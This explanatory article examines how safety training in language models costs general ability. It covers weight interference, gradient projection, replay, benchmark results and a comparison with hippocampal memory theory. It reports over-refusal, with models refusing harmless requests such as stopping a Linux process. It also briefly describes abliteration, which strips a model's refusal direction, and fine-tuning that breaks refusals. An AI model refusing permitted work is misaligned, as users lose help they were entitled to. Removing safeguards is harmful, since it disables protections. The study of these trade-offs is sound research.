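# Interference between safety training and general ability in language models, compared with pattern separation in the brain

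## Safety training and how new learning can disturb old

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline requests that could help someone do harm. Safety training is the part of this further training that deals with harm. After it, the model generally refuses many more harmful requests, but it can also become worse at unrelated tasks, such as recalling facts, solving mathematics problems or keeping to a required format. Researchers call this fall in general ability the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score on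 the same tests afterwards.

One explanation for the tax is interference. A network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights and encodes different inputs with overlapping patterns of activity, so changing the weights for one input also changes the answers to others. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a network trains only on new material and loses much of what it learned before. Memory researchers also attribute some forgetting in the brain to interference, and propose that the hippocampus limits this interference by encoding similar experiences with dissimilar patterns of activity.

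The first question is whether safety training reduces general ability because the two share representations. The second is whether making those representations, or the updates to the network, orthogonal would reduce the loss. Even if sharing is the cause, separation could be a poor remedy, because a network also relies on shared representations to generalise. Sun and colleagues favour the interference explanation but claim only that it accounts for part of the loss. They also list the choice of data, badly specified objectives, poorly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks as factors.

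### How developers train a model

A network's weights are the numbers it multiplies its inputs by to produce an output. Even a small language model usually has a billion or more of them. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from what the developers want. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step, or update, moves all the weights a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate controls how far they move.

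Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of each successive word of the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. After only its initial training, a model might continue with more questions of the same kind, whereas a fine-tuned model answers that it is Paris. For safety, developers pair harmful requests with refusals. They need surprisingly few of these pairs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

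Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged which answer is better. In safety training, the preferred answer is the harmless one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights to increase the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. DPO only widens the gap between the two, and Lambert notes that in practice both answers can lose probability, with the rejected one losing more. Some of that probability may then go to answers that appear nowhere in the training data, which is one way side effects can arise.

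Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same kind of comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward model is only a rough stand-in for what people want, developers subtract a penalty from it:

reward = score − λ × KL divergence

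Here the KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start of the stage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages large changes, whether or not they are useful. It was not enough to prevent InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, from getting worse at standard language tests. To repair these losses, its developers used a form of replay, mixing text from the original training back into the reinforcement learning stage.

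As of 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of all these methods, so there is rarely a clear point where general learning ends and safety training begins. Much of the research simplifies this process. Sun and colleagues, for example, add a safety stage to finished open models with seven or eight billion weights.

Full-parameter fine-tuning lets every weight change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *LoRA*, the 2021 paper that proposed it, reported *LoRA* (2021) as needing up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning of the 175-billion-weight model GPT-3. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the formula in one line: for an input x, a layer with frozen weights W computes

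y = Wx + BAx

where A turns the input into a list of only r numbers and B expands that list to the size of the output. The rank, r, is often as low as 8. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, rank 8 means training about 66,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at the outset, and after training the developers add the product BA into W and run the model as before.

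### Representation and overlap

At every layer, the network turns each request into a long list of numbers, called the request's representation. We can picture this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their overlap, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). An update is also a list of numbers, one per weight, so the same measure applies to updates.

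Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine within a couple of hundredths of zero, so chance alone would produce near-orthogonality. A high cosine needs explaining, and the usual explanation is shared content. Two requests that use the same words in the same kind of sentence get similar representations.

### A benign request and a harmful one

Suppose a simple network receives two requests. In x_A, a user asks how to kill a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a computer program. In x_B, a user asks how to kill a person. Both requests have representations of length 1, and the cosine between them is c. The network is a single linear unit, which multiplies each entry of a representation by a weight and adds the results. An output of +1 means the network complies, and −1 means it refuses. For values in between, the sign determines whether it complies or refuses.

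The unit has already learned to comply with x_A. Starting from weights of zero, one full step on x_A makes the weights equal to x_A, so the answer to x_A is exactly +1. Before any training on x_B, the unit's answer to it is c. With c = 0.8, the unit complies with x_B, the harmful request, because it resembles x_A.

Safety training now asks for −1 on x_B. The answer has to move by −1 − c, which is −1.8. The gradient of the squared error points along x_B, so the full corrective step adds −1.8 times x_B to the weights. This brings the answer to x_B to −1, as intended. It also moves the answer to x_A, by −1.8 times the overlap of 0.8, or −1.44. The new answer to x_A is

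1 + c(−1 − c) = 1 − 1.44 = −0.44

and the unit refuses to explain how to stop a program. With c = 0.1 the same procedure leaves x_A at 0.89, and the benign request still gets its answer. The changeover comes at a cosine of about 0.62. Nothing here depends on the topic being refusal: x_A could be an algebra problem and +1 its correct solution, and the arithmetic of the loss would be identical.

The example is a small case of the theory in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), which analyzes a linear model fitted to one task after another. Each new fit projects the weights onto the set of solutions for the latest task, and the angles between tasks affect how much the model forgets about earlier ones.

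Real chat models have made this mistake. Lambert reproduces a reply from the period of Meta's Llama 2 chat models in which the model declines to help kill a Linux process, saying it is wrong to harm "any living being". Declining harmless requests like this is called over-refusal. Lambert cautions against blaming it entirely on training, since the standing instructions that a company gives its deployed model and the developers' guidelines about what data to collect also contributed.

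Lu and colleagues looked for the mechanism directly. They fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models came to respond safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest to more than 75%, but refusals of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful climbed past 20%. The two kinds of refusal rose together during training. To see why, the researchers used a formula for how one training example affects the answer to another. In outline, the change in the answer to x′ after a small step on x is

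learning rate × error on x × overlap of x and x′

with a further factor that depends on the model's current probabilities for x′. The overlap in this formula is between gradients: it compares the weight changes that would alter the model's output on x with those that would alter its output on x′. For the linear unit these are just the representations, and the overlap is c. In the language model that Lu and colleagues tracked, the overlap between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was high from the start and stayed roughly level throughout training. Fine-tuning on refusals did nothing to pull the two apart. The sample was small, at 25 prompts of each kind, but the pattern is the one that the linear example predicts.

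### Separating the codes or restricting the update

Pattern separation lowers c before the unit learns to refuse. Suppose an earlier layer appends one more number to each representation, +0.8 when the request is about software and −0.8 when it is about a person. The dot product of the two representations falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. The squared length of each rises to 1.64, so the cosine drops to 0.16/1.64, or about 0.1. If the unit learns its two answers on these new representations, rescaled to length 1, its output for the benign request ends at 0.89.

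However, overlap also carries useful learning from one request to another. A unit that has learned to refuse x_B will refuse a paraphrase of it only if the two codes overlap. Giving every request its own orthogonal code would protect every old answer, but developers would have to teach refusal one request at a time. A useful separation has to reduce the overlap between harmful and harmless requests while preserving it within each group.

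Before refusal training, Lu and colleagues added a stage that pushes the middle-layer representations of harmful prompts away from those of harmless lookalikes and pulls prompts of the same kind together. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless but alarming prompts not used in that stage, the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's compliance rose from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell from 95% to 94%. But moving representations in a trained network is itself new learning, and it can disturb what the network learned before. The accuracy of Llama 3 with eight billion weights fell from 61% to 59% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 45% to 39% on the science test OpenBookQA.

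Gradient projection changes the weight update but not the representations. The ordinary update points along x_B. Gradient projection subtracts the part of x_B that lies along x_A, leaving x_B − c·x_A, which is orthogonal to x_A. Adding any multiple of this vector to the weights does not change the answer to x_A.

However, the remaining direction is shorter, so a step along it has less effect. A step of −1.8 moves the answer to x_B by −1.8 × (1 − c²), and at c = 0.8 the factor 1 − c² is only 0.36. The answer to x_B falls from 0.8 to 0.15, so the unit still complies weakly with the harmful request. To reach −1, the step must be divided by 0.36, which makes it −5. The unit then answers +1 to x_A and −1 to x_B, as the developers wanted. This requires a larger total change in the weights, and the change needed grows steeply as the two requests become more alike.

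| Cosine c | Answer to benign request after an ordinary step | 1 − c² | Size of ordinary update | Size of projected update that fully corrects x_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | −0.44 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.85 | 0.10 | 1.95 | 6.24 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2.00 | none exists |

At c = 1 the two requests have the same representation, so no weights can give them different answers. No step, projected or otherwise, would help unless it changed the representations.

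Projection protects only what the developers chose to protect, so a larger update can disturb other abilities more. Imagine another benign request, x_C, that is orthogonal to x_A and has a cosine of 0.3 with x_B. The ordinary step would shift its answer by −0.54, while the projected step would shift it by −1.5, enough to turn a firm yes into a refusal. Practical algorithms therefore protect a whole subspace, built from samples of several abilities, and their success depends on how well those samples represent everything else the model can do.

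LoRA imposes a different restriction by limiting the rank of updates, but low rank does not imply orthogonality. The linear unit has a single row of weights, so every update to it has rank one, the lowest possible, including the step that ruined the answer to x_A. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that LoRA safety updates are nearly orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights, and that this is why they do so little damage. This describes what training finds in practice, which LoRA's formula does not guarantee.

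### Where a deep network differs

A linear unit's inputs stay fixed while it learns, but in a deep network, the earlier layers change the representations that later layers receive. This means the overlap between two requests can shift, and a direction that was safe to move in at the start of training may not be safe a thousand steps later. The formula for the effect of one example on another is also only a first-order approximation, accurate for small steps. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the protection from projection as local and limited to the losses they chose to measure.

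Some of the evidence comes from the opposite problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning damages a model's safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates for an unrelated task may well start out orthogonal to the directions that safety depends on, but that this orthogonality is unstable under gradient descent. In a linear unit with fixed inputs, by contrast, an update along x_B − c·x_A would never change the response to x_A.

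*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports results that are harder to reconcile with the interference explanation. It fine-tuned models on harmless data and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Avoiding training samples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety lowered the success rate in one case from 83.00% to 54.20%, but more than half of the requests still succeeded. The paper concludes that general drift in the weights is enough to break refusals, even without strong conflict. If the same holds when a model learns safety after general ability, removing the conflicting part of each update would recover only some of the alignment tax.

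## How much general ability safety training costs

Published estimates of the alignment tax range from zero to more than 30 percentage points. Much of the spread comes from differences in models and training data, but some comes from how researchers measure the tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, finds that studies of the tax measure different aspects of the trade-off. It recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and task performance together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

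### What the difference in scores measures

The alignment tax as Sun, Zhang and colleagues define it, a plain difference between two scores, is negative if the model improves. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a narrower version for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before giving an answer. They count only harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and treat any improvement as a tax of zero:

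safety tax = max(0, score before − score after)

Either number can mislead when it is an average of several tests. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) fine-tuned four open models, with two to eight billion weights, for safety and reported the change on five benchmarks. Every model's average score rose, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. But the gain came almost entirely from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on it rose by 9 to 14 points. The average over the other four benchmarks fell slightly for three of the models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

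Small test sets are another problem. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that appears in most studies of reasoning models, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a model that solves 40% of them, the standard error is about nine points.

The measured loss of ability also depends on which model is used as the baseline. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied models whose initial training included material about well-behaved AI. These models had no earlier version without that material, so the researchers compared them with separately trained models. The models trained on the material scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across the benchmarks. Their scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, barely changed, while some reasoning scores fell. Training from scratch is too expensive to repeat many times, so the researchers could not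 measure how far two such models would differ by chance. The changed order of the training data may also account for part of the gap.

### Results from 2021 to 2024

Some of the first measurements used a prompt instead of training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) took models of up to 52 billion weights and placed a 4,600-word prompt before each request, made up of 14 invented conversations with a helpful and polite assistant. The large models did about as well on language and coding tests with the prompt as without it. The small models usually did worse with it, and the researchers presumed that it confused them. Because the prompt changed no weights, interference between training updates cannot explain the lower scores.

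OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that, after reinforcement learning, InstructGPT was worse than GPT-3 at two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), at choosing the most likely continuation of a passage (HellaSwag) and at translating French into English. Replaying text from the original training greatly reduced these declines, and raters liked the model's answers just as much.

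Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, so by their standard the model had improved, even though its scores fell on some benchmarks. Most of the training prompts were ordinary requests, such as to write a story, answer a question or brainstorm ideas. The drop in scores therefore comes mainly from learning to follow instructions, and only partly from learning to refuse.

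Later in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to make models both helpful and harmless, and found that the effect depended on size. Small models lost ability on a wide range of tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion weights kept theirs or improved. Lin and colleagues (2024) tried a remedy that needs no old training data. They took a weighted average of the model's weights before and after RLHF:

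new weights = (1 − a) × weights before + a × weights after

Of the methods compared, averaging gave the best balance between reward and retained ability. With a single value of a, it shrinks every change, useful or harmful, by the same proportion, so its success does not show which changes reduced general ability.

### Safety Tax: a large loss in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured a much larger loss. They began with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model. Other researchers had made it by training Qwen-32B-instruct, a chat model with 32 billion weights, on worked solutions to problems. That training had raised the model's scores, but it had also increased the share of harmful test prompts that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

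Huang and colleagues then used full-parameter fine-tuning to teach the reasoning model to refuse. They trained it for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every refusal follows the same line of reasoning, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, an existing dataset, the model reasons at length about a harmful request before responding. They measured general ability with AIME 2024, MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts it had not seen in training and had a separate moderation model judge the answers.

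| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |

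Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy nearly in half. The model scored lower than it had before reasoning training, so completely undoing that training would not explain the whole loss. The evidence for this comes mainly from MATH500, where the final model solved 82 fewer problems than the original chat model. On AIME the difference was one problem. On GPQA it was about ten questions out of 198, which could be chance.

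SafeChain lowered scores much less, by 7 points on average, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful prompts. The SafeChain paper had reported improved reasoning on some tests, whereas Huang and colleagues found lower scores on all three of theirs.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built on the same chat model, testing general ability with GPQA alone. DirectRefusal lowered the score by about 15 points in both. The results with SafeChain were less consistent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. They suspect that it lost little because a related DeepSeek model had written the reasoning in SafeChain, so the text was already close to its own style. LIMO-32B lost 8 points, and its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues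 describe the trade-off between reasoning and safety as seemingly unavoidable in this kind of training, but LIMO-32B lost general ability without becoming safer.

The experiment left out several things that developers normally do. Safety training came last and included no mathematics or science to maintain those abilities. It used only supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning might give different results. The DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The experiment shows how much damage short, narrow training can do, but it is a poor guide to how much ability a model usually loses in safety training.

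### SAVeR² and other measurements from 2026

Sun, Liu and colleagues tried to remove this loss. They used three small reasoning models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, that had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They first trained each model briefly on 100 examples of reasoned refusals, then used reinforcement learning. GPT-4o graded the responses to harmful prompts on whether the reasoning identified the danger, the whole response was free of harmful content, the reasoning and the answer agreed, and the answer offered a useful and safe alternative.

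Two parts of the method, SAVeR², protect general ability. The training mixes in mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, and it applies a form of gradient projection. At each step, the algorithm computes one gradient for safety and another for reasoning, and it projects the safety gradient only when the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative. For a small enough step, this prevents the safety update from increasing the loss on the sampled reasoning problems. For the remaining second-order effect, Sun, Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound that grows with the square of the learning rate. However, the problems most at risk get the least protection, because the algorithm discards the reasoning problems that conflict most with safety at each step. Keeping them would cancel too much of the safety gradient.

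SAVeR² was compared with several other methods on AIME 2024, MATH-500, MMLU and two coding tests, LiveCodeBench and HumanEval. Among these methods, STAR-1 fine-tunes on 1,000 examples of safe reasoning. TARS and AlphaAlign use reinforcement learning designed for safety, while GRPO is a general reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a single score for whether the response was safe.

| Average score on general tests | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion |
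|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 45.94 | 65.50 | 73.35 |
| STAR-1 | 43.45 | 61.46 | 68.70 |
| AlphaAlign | 43.98 | 59.95 | 64.36 |
| TARS | 46.04 | 63.49 | 72.58 |
| GRPO | 44.21 | 61.75 | 72.49 |
| SAVeR² | 47.39 | 64.82 | 73.84 |

DirectRefusal caused a 31-point loss, far more than any of these methods. The largest loss among them was 9 points, for AlphaAlign on the biggest of the three models. TARS lost less than 1 point on two of the models. With SAVeR², the average rose in two models and fell by 0.7 points in the third.

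The individual test results do not support the claim of Sun, Liu and colleagues that SAVeR² effectively eliminates the tax. The 14-billion-weight model's average score rose by 0.49 points, but one extra AIME problem contributed 0.67 points to that average. Its score on MMLU, a steadier measure because it has thousands of questions, fell from 67.65 to 64.55. The seven-billion-weight model solved 56 of 166 LiveCodeBench problems, down from 66, but its scores on two tests of professional work, GDPval and ProfBench, changed by less than 0.4 points.

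Removing parts of the method gives some idea of how much each one helps. Removing gradient projection lowered the seven-billion-weight model's MATH-500 score from 93.06% to 90.60%, and the model solved two fewer LiveCodeBench problems. Removing the reasoning problems from the training mix lowered the MATH-500 score by the same amount, and the model solved six fewer LiveCodeBench problems. On these two tests, including the reasoning problems helped at least as much as projection.

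Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, kept the loss of ability small in a different way. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with only 30 prompts and no gradients. At each step, their algorithm made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scored each copy's answers and moved the weights towards the better copies. Another term pulled the weights back towards their starting values, much as Lin's averaging does after training. The model became safer and largely kept its accuracy on a mathematics test. This was a single case study, and Latif and colleagues leave open whether the method works as well elsewhere.

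### Evidence from large deployed models

Developers seldom publish scores from just before and just after safety training, partly because safety training is rarely a separate stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) comes closer than most reports, giving 21 scores for a 671-billion-weight reasoning model at each stage of its training. The last stage combined rewards for correct reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness reward came from a model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

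During that stage, 18 of the 21 scores rose. AIME 2024 rose from 78.1% to 79.8% and MATH-500 from 95.4% to 97.3%, while MMLU fell slightly, from 91.0% to 90.8%. The only sizeable fall was on C-SimpleQA, a Chinese test of short factual questions, from 66.9% to 63.7%. In the first version of its report, in January 2025, DeepSeek attributed the weak score on this test mainly to refusals after safety training, and estimated that the model would have scored above 70% without it.

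These results suggest that developers can avoid a large loss of general ability like the one in *Safety Tax*, at least when they train reasoning and safety together. The results do not measure the effect of safety training alone, because gains from the reasoning and helpfulness rewards could have offset a loss. To measure that effect, DeepSeek would have had to repeat the stage without the harmlessness reward and compare the two models.

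Sun, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 further safety training. Its reasoning then correctly identified the danger in 73% of harmful prompts, up from 38%, while its score on MMLU, a general test, fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. They report no other general test for that model, so the effect on its mathematics and coding is unknown.

Outsiders also usually cannot obtain the version of a finished model from before safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) studies four open models with 27 to 72 billion weights, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. It creates a substitute for each missing version by abliteration, which removes from the weights a single direction that refusals depend on. The altered model stops refusing but keeps most of its other abilities, so comparing it with the original can show how much refusing reduces general ability. The comparison would miss knowledge that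 the model lost during safety training, because removing the direction would not restore it.

### Lost knowledge, refusals and changed answers

A model can score zero on an equation because it has forgotten how to solve it, refuses to try, stops working too early, or writes the answer in a form the marking program does not recognise. Only the first of these is a loss of knowledge. The remedy depends on the cause, so replaying old material makes sense if knowledge is disappearing, while refusals may call for more harmless examples in the safety data.

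Refusals are the easiest of these to detect. Researchers can count them and recalculate accuracy on only the questions the model attempted, though those may be easier than the ones it refused. They can also remove the refusal direction and run the test again, and if the score recovers, the model still had the knowledge.

Ordinary mathematics tests contain little that looks dangerous, so they can miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents versions of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models that were trained for safety, according to its subtitle, "without Compromising Reasoning Capability". When Sun, Liu and colleagues tested RealSafe-R1 on three sets of harmless prompts that sound alarming, it refused 65% of them on average, compared with about 5% for the model it started from.

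SAVeR² has a similar weakness. Its first version refused 48% of the same harmless prompts. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%, but also lowered the average safety score from 99% to 96%. The safety figures in the main comparison match those of the first version, so the good general scores appear to come from that version too.

A change in how a model answers is harder to spot. Training on DirectRefusal exposed s1.1-32B to the same one-line thought 5,000 times over the five epochs. The model may have learned to cut its reasoning short on every question, including mathematics problems that take pages of working. This could also explain why its score fell below that of the original chat model, which could work through a problem in its answer. Huang and colleagues report accuracy on the general tests but not reasoning length, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

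Researchers could help settle the matter by changing the prompt. They could tell the model to work step by step, or start its reasoning with the first lines of a longer solution, and accept correct answers in any format. A large recovery would mean that the ability had survived but the usual prompt no longer brought it out. Such settings can make a real difference without any training. When Latif and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, the rate of unsafe answers was between 1.7 and 9.1 points higher with it on, depending on the model's size.

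If neither change restores the score, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may be unable to reach it with any ordinary prompt. Researchers can distinguish between the two by briefly retraining the model on a small amount of the old material and seeing how quickly its score returns. Rapid recovery suggests that much of the original learning remained. Psychologists use the same reasoning when people relearn a forgotten list faster than they first learned it, an effect called savings.

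Retraining needs a control because a model can quickly learn an ability it never had. s1.1-32B originally learned to reason from only about 1,000 worked solutions, so recovery after another 1,000 would be weak evidence that its reasoning had survived safety training. Researchers should therefore give the original chat model the same retraining and check that the safety-trained model improves clearly faster. For factual knowledge, they can retrain the model on half of the facts it now gets wrong and test it on the other half. Improvement on the second half would mean that the model had retained those facts, because new learning would help only with the first half.

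*EvalSafetyGap* reviews studies of whether safety training changes a model's refusals more easily than its knowledge and reasoning. It finds evidence consistent with this in some models, but not enough to show that knowledge and reasoning are generally unaffected. Recovering these abilities would not rule out interference either. As the Linux example showed, a model can refuse a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one, and this is interference even though the model retains the information needed to answer.

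## The theory of two complementary memory systems

Psychologists came across catastrophic forgetting in the late 1980s, while using small neural networks as models of human memory. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the best-known demonstration in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they first trained a network on the 17 sums that include a one (from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two, without going back to the first set. Within five rounds, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero.

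New learning also interferes with old learning in people, but less severely than in networks. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood taught people to respond to each nonsense syllable in a list with an adjective, and then taught them a different adjective for each syllable. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with an extra input indicating which list to recall. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) compare the results in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. People could still recall more than half of the first list after they had stopped improving on the second. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it gave any correct answers on the second.

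Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that studied items one after another. Ratcliff also found that further learning could make these networks worse at telling studied items from new ones, whereas people usually get better at this when they study a list for longer.

The early experiments used a strict test, which counted an item as forgotten unless every output came within 0.5 of its original target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured savings in relearning, and found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later work also found deeper losses, so the forgetting was real, though the strict test overstated some of it.

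French tried to reduce overlap by slightly raising the activity of the busiest units in the network's middle layer and lowering the rest, so that each item used only a few units. This reduced forgetting when there were not too many items to learn, but networks with such sparse codes were worse at handling new examples. McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, which eliminated catastrophic interference in its later learning. French explains that the new items then resembled familiar ones, so learning them did little to disrupt what the network already knew.

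Extensive initial training does not always protect a language model from interference. s1.1-32B had such training, but fine-tuning on short refusals still seriously lowered its scores. Initial training helps most when the new answers follow the old pattern, and a one-line refusal is very different from a worked solution.

### A network that learns about living things

McClelland and colleagues took the forgetting as a clue to how the brain works. They reasoned that the part of the brain that holds general knowledge might have the same weakness as these networks, and that a second system might compensate for it.

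Their main example is a network David Rumelhart designed to learn simple facts about plants and animals. Its input is the name of a thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and it has to turn on the correct outputs, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". The names refer to eight specific things (two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish) and to broader categories such as "bird" and "plant". Each name feeds into a layer of eight units, and the activity of those units is the network's representation of the thing.

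The network's inputs for "robin" and "canary" were no more alike than its inputs for "robin" and "oak". McClelland and colleagues trained the network for 500 passes through the facts, mixing them together and changing the weights a little each time. After 25 passes the representations were still arbitrary, and the oak's was closest to the canary's. By 200 passes the network had separated plants from animals, and by 500 it had also separated birds from fish and trees from flowers. The robin and the canary ended up with similar representations because the network had to give similar answers about them.

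This overlap helped the network generalize when they added a sparrow. They taught the network only what kind of thing a sparrow is, while continuing to train it on the old facts. The network gave the sparrow a representation close to those of the other two birds, and could then answer questions about what sparrows can do and have, even though it had never been trained on those facts.

A penguin is harder to learn because it is a bird that swims and cannot fly. McClelland and colleagues taught it to the trained network in two ways, with the same learning rate. When they presented the penguin alone, the network learned it quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and cannot fly. Its answers about birds became much worse, while its answers about fish improved slightly because a fish can do everything a penguin can. When they interleaved the penguin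 with the old facts, the network took much longer to learn it, but eventually did so with barely any damage to its earlier learning.

### What replay does to the weights

The linear unit from the Linux example shows why interleaving works. At a cosine of 0.8, the safety step on the harmful request, x_B, left the answer to the benign request, x_A, at −0.44. Suppose the developers replay x_A. A full step restores its answer to +1 but also moves the answer to x_B from −1 to 0.15. A second step on x_B returns its answer to −1 and lowers the answer to x_A, this time only to 0.08.

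Each such round multiplies the remaining error on x_A by c², which is 0.64. The answer to x_A is 0.85 after five rounds and 0.98 after ten. Replay needs more rounds when the two requests are more alike. At a cosine of 0.95, each round shrinks the error by only about 10%, so reaching 0.98 takes about 45 rounds.

Under replay, this unit's weights approach 5x_A − 5x_B. Gradient projection reaches the same weights in a single step. The results match because both methods change the weights only by adding multiples of x_A and x_B, and only one combination of the two gives both correct answers. The unit's output for the unprotected request x_C therefore shifts by the same amount under both methods.

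In a deep network, replay and projection can have different effects because replay lets the representations change. As the network learned about the penguin through interleaving, it adjusted its representations of similar animals to accommodate the new information. Projection that protects a fixed subspace allows less of this adjustment. However, replay requires old examples, or something close to them, throughout training.

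### Why one system is not enough

The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is responsible for most of perception, language and thought. The hippocampus is a much smaller structure deep inside each temporal lobe. In the 1950s, surgeons removed large parts of both hippocampi and the surrounding tissue from a patient known as HM. Afterwards he could form hardly any new memories of facts or events, but his intelligence was intact and he still remembered his more distant past.

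McClelland and colleagues propose that each experience changes the connections in the neocortex only slightly, while the hippocampus stores a compressed version of it almost at once. Later, a fragment of the experience can reactivate the whole hippocampal pattern, which recreates much of the original activity in the neocortex. This reactivation also happens spontaneously during rest and sleep. Each replay changes the neocortex a little more, until it can support the memory without the hippocampus.

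A simple rule for learning how often two units are active together shows why the neocortex has to be slow:

change in weight = ε × (product of the two activities − current weight)

Here ε is the learning rate. If it is 1, the weight reflects only the latest experience. If it is 0.01, the weight averages over roughly the last hundred experiences, which gives a far better estimate of what the world is usually like. But each experience then changes the result by only 1%, too little for you to remember where you parked this morning. Small steps also help in a network with several layers, because changing one weight alters the effect of changing the others.

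Remembering a single event requires large changes to the network's connections, which disrupt other memories least when the codes for different events hardly overlap. However, such codes would have prevented the network from inferring that a sparrow can fly. A single system would therefore face a trade-off between learning one event quickly and learning what many events have in common. In the theory, the neocortex has overlapping codes and a low learning rate, while the hippocampus has separated codes and a high learning rate.

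The hippocampus itself also needs separated codes, because it has to keep each memory for weeks or years while it stores others. If the codes overlapped heavily, it would forget catastrophically. O'Reilly, Norman and McClelland attribute the separation partly to sparse activity, and recordings from rats show that far fewer neurons fire at once in the hippocampus than in the region that sends it input.

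In this theory, the brain protects its general knowledge through slow learning and replay rather than pattern separation. McClelland and colleagues considered making the codes in the neocortex overlap less, and accepted that this would reduce interference, but rejected the idea because it would impair generalisation.

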